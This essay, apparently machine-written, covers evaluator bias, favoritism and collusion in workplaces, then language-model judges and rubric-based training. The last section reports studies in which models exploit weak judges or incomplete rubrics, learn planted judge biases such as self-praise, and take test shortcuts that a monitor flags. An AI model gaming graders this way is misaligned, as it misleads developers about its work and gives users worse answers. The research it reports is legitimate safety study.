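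Senior management assigned pickers and managers to fields each day, so the same picker worked under different managers. Bandiera and colleagues treated a picker and a manager as connected if they came from the same country, arrived at about the same time, or lived within five caravans of each other. They compared each picker's output under connected managers with that picker's output under other managers, which rules out the explanation that good pickers are better at making friends with managers.

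In the first half of the season, managers earned a fixed wage. In a 2006 draft of the paper, Bandiera and colleagues estimated that a picker's output, and so her pay, was 9.5% higher on days when she was connected to her manager. The advantage was larger when fewer of the other pickers in the field were connected to the manager, as one would expect if a manager could help only a few people at once.

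On June 27 the farm added a bonus for managers, based on the average output of the pickers in the field. The advantage of being connected disappeared. Managers now helped the most able pickers, whether or not they were connected.

This change also indicates that favoritism had been reducing the farm's output. If helping friends had been the best way to raise average output, the bonus would have given managers more reason to do it. All the managers got the bonus on the same date, so something else that changed in late June could be partly responsible, but only if it affected connected pickers differently from the rest.

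Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2006) report in *Incentives for Managers and Inequality Among Workers* that the managers' bonus raised the pickers' average output by 21%. At least half of the increase came from a change in who picked, because the general manager, who also got a bonus, gave the least able workers fewer days and fired some of them. Output also became more unequal, since managers helped the pickers who were already fastest.

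The farm reduced favoritism by paying the evaluators according to a formula, and it guarded against gaming by withholding the bonus if the quality of picking declined. This worked because the farm could weigh the fruit. A school that could measure teaching that well would need the head's judgment much less. Prendergast and Topel point out that giving supervisors a share of the profit also brings back the temptation to underpay workers.

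### The benefit of the doubt

An organization without such a measure can try to give its evaluators better information. Brown (2026), in *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers*, tested this with about 2,000 teachers in about 150 schools of the Pakistani chain that Andrabi and Brown studied. In some schools the manager's rating set the teacher's raise, and in others it served only as feedback. Brown also randomly selected teachers whom managers had to observe at least once a month. Those teachers received 50% more observations in the three months before the ratings were due, and managers judged their performance about twice as accurately.

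Brown converted each rating into the raise it would bring and compared men and women whose teaching was similar, using test scores, attendance and classroom videos. When ratings were only feedback, the two groups did equally well, at $1,306 for men and $1,315 for women. When ratings set pay, men got $1,446 and women $1,101, which is 24% less. Among teachers whose pay was at stake, extra observation cut the gap from $343 to $98. (These amounts look too large for teachers who earn about $4,000 a year and can get a raise of at most 10%, so the proportions are safer to rely on than the dollars.)

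Brown's explanation is close to Prendergast and Topel's. Managers are more reluctant to give a low raise to some people than to others, and the more the raise depends on the manager, the more this reluctance affects it. Brown adds that managers mind giving an inaccurate rating less when they aren't sure what the accurate one would be. A manager with only a vague impression of someone's teaching can give him the benefit of the doubt more easily than one who has watched several of his lessons.

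The managers were not obviously prejudiced. Most of them were women, and their answers to questions about women and work were more progressive than the average in a sample of richer countries. Teachers didn't think the managers were biased against women. But teachers may not notice this kind of favoritism, so it is less reassuring that teachers paid on manager ratings in Andrabi and Brown's trial reported no more favoritism than others.

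To find out what the managers were thinking, Brown asked about 240 public school principals to rank hypothetical teachers. Principals who believed the score would affect pay rated teachers with a non-working spouse 0.20 standard deviations higher than other teachers, whether the teacher was a man or a woman. When pay wasn't at stake, the spouse's job made no difference. Among married teachers in Pakistan, 74% of women but only 20% of men have a working spouse, so managers who seemed to favor men may have been trying to help single-income families.

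That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because Brown didn't know which teachers in the trial had working spouses. The main result, the effect of the stakes on the gap, was also no longer statistically significant when she measured raises as a percentage of salary instead of in dollars. It seems that managers gave higher ratings mainly to men who already had high salaries, for whom each percentage point was worth more. She also couldn't establish that extra observation helped women more when pay was at stake than when it wasn't.

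The chain used a forced distribution, which rules out general leniency and keeps ratings from bunching in one band. It doesn't stop favoritism, because a manager can still raise one teacher's rating by lowering another's.

### Shifting criteria at a bank

Supervisors at the retail bank that Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied could choose how to weight the measures on a bonus scorecard, which in principle let them emphasize the best predictors of future results. But according to the Management And Accounting Web summary, they gave no extra weight to the nonfinancial measures that better predicted financial results. They gave more weight to measures that came with targets and, among financial and customer measures, preferred objective ones to subjective ones.

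Discretion did not improve the weights as its supporters would hope, and supervisors seem to have preferred measures that were easy to use. The bank eventually replaced the plan with a formula. Changing the criteria from one period to the next would look like favoritism to anyone who was rated lower as a result, so employees' complaints of favoritism don't prove that supervisors had favorites. Such changes would weaken incentives even without favoritism, since employees who can't tell what will count don't know what to work on.

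### When high ratings may be right

A supervisor who gives higher ratings than her colleagues may be lenient, or she may be better at getting good work out of people. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2020) asked how far differences between supervisors' ratings reflect real differences in productivity. CCP's research brief on their findings, *Supervisors and performance systems* (2017), concludes that supervisors' rating habits plausibly reflect real productivity differences.

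If so, a forced distribution can do harm. Suppose one team's work deserves an average of 75 and another's deserves 60. If both supervisors must give the same number of top and bottom ratings, some people on the better team will get low ratings for work that would have earned high ratings on the other. A supervisor who has improved her team's work also loses some of her ability to reward that improvement. The brief recommends training supervisors to rate fairly and letting them keep their flexibility.

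Real leniency may also do some good. *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (Bol, 2011) found that employees with more lenient managers tended to perform better afterward, possibly because they felt fairly treated. Employees whose managers compressed ratings tended to improve less. Leniency and compression were both more common where managers found it harder to gather information and where they had strong relationships with their employees.

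These are correlations, and a strong relationship with a manager could lead to both generous ratings and better work. But the pattern matches the example of Ana, Beth and Carol, where adding 15 points to every rating didn't change the reward for improvement, while compression halved it. This suggests that a firm should worry less about a high average than about ratings that hardly differ, at least until so many people reach the top of the scale that leniency also compresses the ratings.

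## Evaluator capture and the oversight of evaluators

Evaluator capture occurs when a supervisor serves the interests of the people she evaluates instead of the organization's. Some supervisors give good ratings because they get something in return. A head teacher who rates all her staff highly has fewer arguments with them, finds volunteers for the school play more easily, and runs a school that looks good to the officials above her.

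Capture differs from favoritism in its motive. A supervisor with favorites gives money to people she likes, while a captured supervisor sides with her staff because she gains by it, even if she likes none of them. Capture also differs from flattery, which changes the supervisor's opinion. A captured supervisor knows the truth and reports something else, so the extra classroom visits that helped managers in Brown's study judge more accurately would not make her more honest.

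Evaluators can be captured without being bribed. The sociologist Michel Crozier found in the 1960s that managers at a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly had trouble learning from foremen what went on in the shops, because the foremen usually sided with the employees. He thought that supervisors often falsified information out of common sense, and even in the general interest, so that the group could reach its required results.

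### A deal behind the owner's back

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) cites Crozier's findings as part of the evidence for a theory of such alliances, which appeared in a journal the next year (Tirole, 1986). The model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. Only the worker produces anything, and the owner can't see how hard the worker tries. The supervisor sees some of the worker's effort and reports on it to the owner, who can base pay on the report.

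If the owner can observe every payment among owner, supervisor and worker, honest reports cost little to obtain. The owner pays the supervisor a flat salary, so she gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker according to her report. This seems to solve the earlier problem of employers calling good work poor to save the bonus, since the supervisor isn't spending her own money.

Hiring a supervisor to evaluate a worker fails if the two can exchange favors in secret. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an inspector checks a sample and can understate the number of faults. The owner would like to cut the worker's pay for each fault. But the worker can share the pay he keeps with the inspector if she hides faults, so she always makes the report that brings the two of them the most money. The owner then learns nothing from her reports and would do better not to hire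 her.

The owner can try to outbid the worker. Suppose taking care costs the worker $20 a batch, and the inspector finds a fault in 10% of careful batches and 50% of careless ones. Each fault costs the firm $100, so care saves it $40 a batch on average. The inspector can hide a fault but can't invent one, because she has to show the faulty part.

A fine of $50 for each reported fault is just enough to make the worker careful. His base pay covers the fines he can expect, so his care costs the firm $20 a batch overall. If the inspector earns $10 a batch and never makes deals, the firm gains $10 from the arrangement.

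When the inspector finds a fault, though, the worker would give up to $50 to keep her from reporting it. Favors are less useful than cash, so suppose a favor costing him $50 is worth only $30 to her. The firm then has to pay her $30 for each fault she reports. One in ten carefully made batches has a fault, so this adds an average of $3 a batch.

| Value to the inspector of a favor that costs the worker $50 | Reward needed per reported fault | Average cost per batch | Firm's gain per batch |
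|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $30 | $30 | $3 | $7 |
| $50 | $50 | $5 | $5 |

If the inspector's salary were $18 a batch instead of $10, an incorruptible inspector would still earn the firm $2 a batch. But in the middle row, the firm would lose $1 by hiring her. It could recover the cost of the reward by cutting her salary if she didn't mind her income depending on luck, but Tirole assumes that she does.

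The reward also grows with the worker's incentive. If care cost him twice as much, the fine would have to double, and so would the reward. Tirole concludes that the possibility of secret deals greatly limits the incentive schemes an organization can use. In this example, the reward also leaves the inspector with no reason to help the worker improve, because she earns an average of $3 a batch from a careful worker and $15 from a careless one.

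A worker can also make the deal earlier, by paying the supervisor to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the owner can sometimes ignore it.

### Paying too little for honesty

Suppose the firm in the example offers the inspector only $20 for each reported fault. She will still hide a fault in return for a favor worth more than $20 to her. Providing such a favor costs the worker about $33, which he prefers to a $50 fine. The reward therefore increases the favor he must offer, but the fault still goes unreported.

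Something similar happened when the Pakistani province of Punjab introduced performance pay for property tax collectors. According to *Tax Farming Redux*, most properties in the affected areas paid no more tax, but their owners reported higher bribes. The study's explanation is that performance pay strengthened the collectors' bargaining position, since a taxpayer now had to offer more to avoid a reassessment. Where collusion broke down, taxpayers paid substantially more tax. Taxpayers aren't employees, but a collector assessing their property is in much the same position as the inspector.

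### Making deals harder

Tirole describes one case where secret deals do no harm. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk and the owner can observe the financial result, the owner can take a fixed sum and let the supervisor keep whatever the business earns beyond it. The supervisor then loses money when she hides bad work. The fruit farm's bonus for managers was a milder version of this arrangement.

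Few supervisors could bear so much risk, but an organization can give them a share of the incentive. *The Allocation of Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations* (Deserranno, Caria and colleagues, 2024) found that in a health program in Sierra Leone, dividing incentives equally between frontline workers and supervisors raised completed visits by 61% compared with giving them all to one group. This shows that supervisors' incentives can greatly affect output, though it isn't direct evidence about whether they make evaluations honest.

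An organization can also limit how well supervisors and workers get to know each other. A bargain to hide faults has to be a relational contract, so it is more credible when both sides expect to work together for a long time. Tirole uses this point to explain why organizations hire outside consultants and why some governments have independent, mobile corps of civil servants. However, newcomers know less about the work they judge. Hiding the evaluator's identity, as in the Chinese trial, might also help by leaving workers unsure whom to bargain with.

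Tirole expects organizations to rely on impersonal rules and to give supervisors less discretion than their knowledge would seem to justify. Milgrom recommended similar limits because lobbying wastes time, but Tirole's argument for them holds even if nobody spends time lobbying.

### When workers choose the winner

Spreading the judgment among many people is another possible safeguard. Kala and McKelway (2026) tested this in *Power to the Personnel?*, a firm-level randomized trial in India. The trial compared letting workers vote on who would receive an award and a bonus, letting a manager choose, and choosing at random.

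The vote improved attendance and the manager's choice improved productivity. According to a summary on the website Altiorem, the gains were 11% and 6%. Managers tended to choose people who were productive and came to work. Vote winners also had good attendance, but they were more sociable and more likely to share the reward with co-workers in exchange for votes.

Sharing the prize is the kind of side payment Tirole had in mind. Suppose ten workers vote on a $100 prize. A candidate who gives $5 each to six of them wins a majority and keeps $70. Each voter gains $5 and bears almost none of the firm's loss when the prize goes to the wrong person, so votes are cheap to buy.

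The vote did bring more people to work, and the manager's choice had a drawback, because workers in that group discussed their work with each other less. The trial doesn't rule out favors between workers and managers, but it does show that giving more people a say doesn't by itself prevent capture.

### Watching the supervisors in Punjab

The most direct test of oversight comes from Punjab's agricultural extension service, whose field staff advise farmers and hold group trainings. Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri ran a randomized trial there across 131 tehsils (sub-districts) for *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*. Their earlier draft, *Incentivizing Frontline Workers and their Supervisors* (2024), describes the design in more detail.

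About 2,600 field staff recorded their work on a phone app that logged times and locations. Some tehsils continued without bonuses, while in the rest staff could earn a monthly base payment of 7% of salary, plus up to another 15% for good performance. The money came from an existing travel budget (Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri, 2019, *Carrots or sticks*).

In one group of tehsils, a formula set the bonus according to attendance, visits, distance traveled and other measures from the app. In another, supervisors could see the same data but gave out bonuses as they liked. Supervisors in the third group had the same freedom, but senior officials received a monthly report on each supervisor's tehsil. It covered the staff's performance and some of the supervisor's own work, such as scheduling trainings and dealing with leave requests on time. The reports did not directly affect supervisors' pay,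 though some might hope that a good one would help them get promoted.

All three schemes increased contact with farmers. Under the formula, the increase came mainly from repeat visits to the same people, while supervisors under oversight scheduled more group trainings and extended the service to more places. *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* also finds that oversight reduced favoritism, tied bonuses more closely to merit, and improved marginalized farmers' yields and access to advice. The 2024 draft found no clear effect on average wheat yields under any scheme, so the benefit seems concentrated among farmers the service had tended to neglect.

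In the draft, supervisors without oversight gave slightly larger bonuses to staff who shared their *zaat*, or caste, and oversight removed this advantage. A one-standard-deviation increase in the measure of shared caste was associated with a bonus about 94 rupees a month larger, or roughly 2% of the average bonus. Among staff with trainings to run, the difference between supervisors with and without oversight could have been due to chance.

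Oversight did not make supervisors less generous. With or without it, they gave one of the two higher bonuses about 60% of the time, compared with 10% under the formula. This looks like capture, since supervisors had good reason to please their staff with the department's money, although the department wanted to pay out more of its travel budget to field staff and senior officials may have had no objection. Because supervisors were so generous, the formula cost about half as much as the other schemes, so its weaker results for farmers came from a smaller budget.

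### Did the formula hurt quality?

*Hierarchy and Performance Pay* finds that meetings became longer under all three schemes, although Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that paying for visits will make them shorter or more careless. In the 2024 draft, group meetings ran 12 to 14 minutes longer than the usual 62, with no clear difference between the formula and the supervisors' schemes.

This is evidence against the usual worry about formulas, but it has limits. Longer meetings aren't necessarily more useful, and they may have helped staff earn a bonus, because the formula also rewarded the share of time spent on extension work. The repeat visits under the formula look like a distortion, since it paid for the number of visits whether or not they reached anyone new. According to the draft, staff under the formula made about 19 more farmer visits a month, more than twice the increase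 in either of the other groups, but farmers' own reports showed no clear improvement in access.

### Gaming one level up

The reports to senior officials measured supervisors by numbers, which can encourage gaming at any level. A supervisor who wants a good report could schedule unneeded trainings and neglect the parts of her job that the report leaves out. The 2024 draft allows a rough check.

| Supervisor's task | Listed among the report's contents | Change under oversight |
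|---|---|---|
| Scheduling trainings for field staff | Yes | Up 6.7 percentage points, from about 42% of staff |
| Dealing with leave requests | Yes | No clear change |
| Making field visits | No | No clear change |

Supervisors neither handled more leave requests nor made fewer field visits, though they probably would have done both if they had worked only to improve the report. Leave approvals did rise by 13 percentage points under the formula, where senior officials received no such report. Genicot and colleagues think staff there pressed their supervisors to approve leave because it affected their bonuses. If so, supervisors responded to pressure from subordinates on this task but not to attention from senior officials.

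The extra trainings mostly seem to have taken place. Field staff under oversight completed nearly two more a month, and a separate phone survey found weak evidence that more farmers knew of meetings in their villages. It is less clear whether the trainings did much good, because farmers' scores on a short test of farming knowledge did not improve under any scheme. The department had planned to update the advice staff gave but never did. A supervisor could therefore earn a better report, without dishonesty, by arranging more meetings at which farmers learned little.

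The trial can't show what would happen if more depended on the reports. Only about half of the supervisors said their seniors had acted on the reports, and when asked how a good report might benefit them, 79% mentioned personal satisfaction and 21% promotion. The reports also began a year after the bonuses, which left less time to learn how to game the reports.

Under the formula, field staff's results clustered suspiciously around the bonus thresholds for only one measure, the number of farmers at each training, which was also the only measure they reported entirely themselves. This suggests that if the stakes rose, gaming would be most likely in self-reported measures. Supervisors likewise enter their own training schedules, so an organization that paid them for scheduling would need an independent check that the trainings took place.

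### Who checks the overseer?

An organization can instead have someone check the evaluator's judgments. Suppose the firm in the earlier example rechecks one in ten of the batches the inspector passes and fines her $300 for each hidden fault it finds. Hiding a fault now costs her $30 on average, as much as the worker's favor is worth to her, so the firm no longer has to reward her for honesty.

But the person who rechecks the inspector's work can make deals too. An inspector facing a $300 fine would offer the checker far more than the $50 the worker could offer her. A heavier fine lets the firm check less often, but it also raises the amount the inspector would pay for the checker's silence.

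Adding another overseer helps only if that person has less to gain from a deal than the overseer below. In Punjab, auditors phoned one randomly chosen farmer for each field worker every month to verify the app's records. Farmers are useful witnesses because they have little reason to lie for an official they barely know. But the auditors took the phone numbers from the workers' own reports, so a worker could have listed farmers who would cover for him.

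An overseer can also do harm without making deals. Bandiera, Best and colleagues studied 600 government purchasing officers in Punjab for *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2020). When the government shifted authority from the officers' monitors to the officers themselves, the prices they paid fell by 9% with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. The results suggest that the monitors cared less about saving public money than the officers did. Performance pay for the officers had little effect on average and lowered prices only where the monitor did not delay approvals.

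## Language-model judges and how reward hacking moves to them

Developers who train language models also have to choose between a formula and judgment. A fixed grader applies the same rule to every answer and takes little compute. A language-model judge with a rubric can assess much more, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of the grader's.

### Why developers turned to judges

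Language-model judges let developers train models on tasks that have no answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, and another model judged the answers against these rubrics.

In one comparison, models were trained on health questions and tested on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. A model scored 24% after training with a judge that gave marks out of ten, 32% with a judge that also had a reference answer, and 36% with a judge that had a rubric for each question. HealthBench uses rubrics too, which may favor rubric training. But on a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, rubric-trained models also did better than those trained on marks alone.

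Fixed graders can fail even on tasks that seem to suit them. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team that develops the Qwen language models trained a model to repair software and rewarded it when its repair passed a set of tests. On average across three benchmarks, 29% of attempts passed the tests but triggered a monitor for shortcuts, such as looking up the original programmers' repair. Another 40% passed without triggering it. When the team penalized shortcuts during training, the first share fell to 0.6% and the second rose to 61%. However, the team used the same monitor to penalize shortcuts and to measure them, so an attempt that passed through a shortcut the monitor failed to detect would count towards the 61%.

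Test designers try to close such gaps in advance. The benchmark in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs the model's code under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the reward, and one of its graders is designed to fail any program that always prints the most common answer. A grader can also pass work that breaks the task's requirements without any sign of deliberate exploitation. In one case from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a model wrote all seven required tests but passed despite putting them in the wrong file.

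In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that an answer key gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A rubric can also reward the reasoning, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes that rubrics complement answer keys rather than merely replacing them. But training against a judge rewards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that score well because the judge misses their flaws.

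The Qwen Team ran into this problem when it trained models to build web pages. Judges that scored pages from screenshots and source code tended to favor longer code, so the trained models wrote more and more of it. The problem did not appear with a judge that scored recordings of the pages being used in a browser.

### How a rubric turns into a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward for an answer as

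$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if not. Good features have positive weights and bad features have negative ones. An answer earns the points for a bad feature by avoiding it, so the reward always falls between 0 and 1.

Suppose a patient has had chest pain for an hour and asks what to do. The model replies, "Call an ambulance now. Tell them if the pain spreads to your arm." A made-up rubric might score the reply like this:

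| Criterion | Weight | True of the reply? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Names two other warning signs | 3 | No, only one | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Tells her to drive herself to the hospital | −2 | No | 2 |

The reply earns 9 of the 12 available points, so its reward is 0.75. Gunjal and colleagues note that a fixed grader is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion that a program can check.

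During training, the model writes a batch of answers to the same question, 16 in both of these studies. Training then makes answers that score above the batch's average more likely. If the judge mistakenly accepts one warning sign as two, the reply above scores 1 instead of 0.75, and naming the second sign would not raise its score. Random mistakes act like noise because they tend to cancel out over thousands of answers, but a mistake the judge makes every time acts like distortion because training steers the model toward answers that benefit from it.

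### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of this happens. They trained the same small model, with seven billion parameters, in four separate runs, two on about 12,500 medical questions and two on about 19,800 science questions. In each subject, a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) supplied the reward in one run and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in the other. The other training settings were identical.

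The training judge's score was the proxy reward. The reference reward came from a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel's scores never affected training.

Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it erred mostly by giving too much credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 20% of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4%.

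Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 held-out questions in each subject. They identified the criteria that the training judge credited at that check but not at the previous one, and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria are worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 39 points, the share is 39%.

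| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These shares are conservative in one respect, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if no panel member agrees with the judge. But they cover only new credit, so the 65% is not the undeserved share of the model's total reward. A criterion that the judge credits, drops and credits again also counts more than once.

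Training under the weak judge improved the model at first. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. It then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the weak judge's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only the weak judge's score would have seen no reason to stop. The model's HealthBench score similarly rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277, while the model trained under the strong judge reached 0.316.

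Larger models had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models wrote better answers by the panel's standard, but the undeserved share of their new credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found models learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses, again with medical and science rubrics. However, the largest of these models is small by the standards of leading developers, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

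### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion, as in the example with one warning sign instead of two. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the explanation the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea but did not make the specific point.

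The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both judges made each kind in nearly the same proportion, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from the flaws of one judge. That seems plausible, though language models also sorted the mistakes into kinds, which may have created some of the similarity.

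The finding also depends on whether the panel was right. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions in each subject. On a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, about as close to the experts as human graders usually are to one another. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

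The strong judge scored 80 in both subjects, so by this test it was as accurate as the panel. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credit given under the strong judge. Panel error is a less likely explanation for the rise under the weak judge, because the same panel found no such rise under the strong one. However, the test used expert grades of answers from other models, and the panel might be less accurate on answers from a model trained to score well on rubrics.

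A panel of leading models is also expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't need one. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks for without being shown it. Under the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end of training, but under the weak judge it stopped shrinking or began to widen. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

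### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

A model can also raise its reward when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the reply about chest pain names a second warning sign, then adds three paragraphs of loosely related advice, some of it false. The reward rises from 0.75 to 1. The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric has no criterion for false statements or padding. A better judge would detect when a reply names only one warning sign, but the rubric would have to change for the bad advice to lower the reward.

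To test whether this happened in practice, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained under the strong judge and from the same model before rubric training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubric.

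| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting may be one reason. About 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% went to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

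Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than anticipating every way it could mislead or ramble. A model trained on such a list learns to mention more. For a given question, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false statements, but not a higher proportion of false statements. The answers may have become less reliable mainly because they made more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether training on more balanced rubrics would prevent the decline.

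The evaluators "without the rubric" still had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The 78.4% may partly reflect these instructions, since evaluators with different ones might have penalized the trained model's long answers less. No human compared the two sets of answers, so it is uncertain how many doctors or patients would have shared the preference. However, many readers would probably notice the drop of nearly three points in conciseness.

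The decline was smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points. Its score on HealthBench's rubrics rose over the same period, so even criteria written by doctors can miss some of what makes an answer worse.

Compared with the weak judge, a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. But even in the strong-judge science run, which came closest to a tie, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

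### Rubric training that people preferred

Rubric training sometimes improves answers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. A fixed copy of the original model judged the plans using rubrics drawn from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 research goals, and preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time.

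Two precautions may help explain the better result. Goel and colleagues penalized plans longer than 750 words, because plans had grown longer and longer in early trials. They also had a stronger model that played no part in training score the plans. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising but the stronger model's scores no longer rose as fast, so they used the version from step 100.

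The experts still saw some of the problems that Mahmoud and colleagues found. They judged the trained model's plans better at meeting the stated requirements, but preferred them only 44% of the time for clarity and 36% for feasibility. The training judge had rewarded the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, but the stronger model rated them as less efficient than before.

Other researchers are trying to make the rubric itself harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates exploitation before training and repairs the gaps it finds, while *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes some criteria at each step.

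### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, such as a liking for long answers, flattery or its own output. This makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to a judge. They used the same model in two roles, once to score each answer against the rubric and once to check it for a particular habit. The model in training received

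$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5. A mediocre answer with a rubric score of 0.6 and the favored habit would therefore receive 1.1, more than a better answer that scored 0.9 without it.

Wang and colleagues tested four habits: using certain words, following a set format, adding kind phrases and praising one's own answer. They trained a model with four billion parameters in eight settings, pairing each habit with two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

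They dated the start of exploitation to the first step where the biased reward was clearly higher than the clean one and the habit was common among the highest-scoring answers. Any cutoff for "clearly" or "common" is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations and used the most frequent result. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings.

| Task | Favored habit | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
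|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Kindly phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health questions | Set format | Not reported | None |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Kindly phrases | Not reported | None |

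The odds ratio compares how common a habit was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. A ratio above 1 means the habit was more common in good answers. If 20% of good answers and 32% of poor ones contained self-praise, for example, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio about 0.53.

In both tasks, the model began to exploit the bias sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the rubric reinforces a habit that is common in good answers, so the model soon produces it often enough to collect the bonus. When a habit appears mostly in poor answers, the rubric score discourages it.

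The evidence for this pattern is thin because it rests on only three habits in each task. If timing had nothing to do with the odds ratio, both sets of three would still fall in this order by chance one time in 36. The highest ratios are also close to 1, so the results mainly suggest that exploitation comes later when a habit is associated with poor work. Wang and colleagues think the habit was too rare in the two settings without exploitation for the model to discover it in the time available.

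A bonus of half the rubric's full range is a very large bias, so they also varied its size in two settings. In health answers, a smaller bonus of 0.3 delayed the model's exploitation of the favored words from step 91 to step 133 but did not prevent it. With a bonus of 1, exploitation began at step 70.

Some habits also spread more slowly than others after the model had found them. In five of the six cases, the habit's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the set format, which was hard for the model to produce. When Wang and colleagues directly asked for each habit, the model produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A more capable model would probably have less trouble with the format.

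The biases also reduced what the models gained from training, and the bias toward self-praise did the most harm. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge and 36.1 after training with the judge that favored self-praise. On a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. The models that exploited a judge's preference for certain words or kindly phrases in health answers still scored slightly higher than before training.

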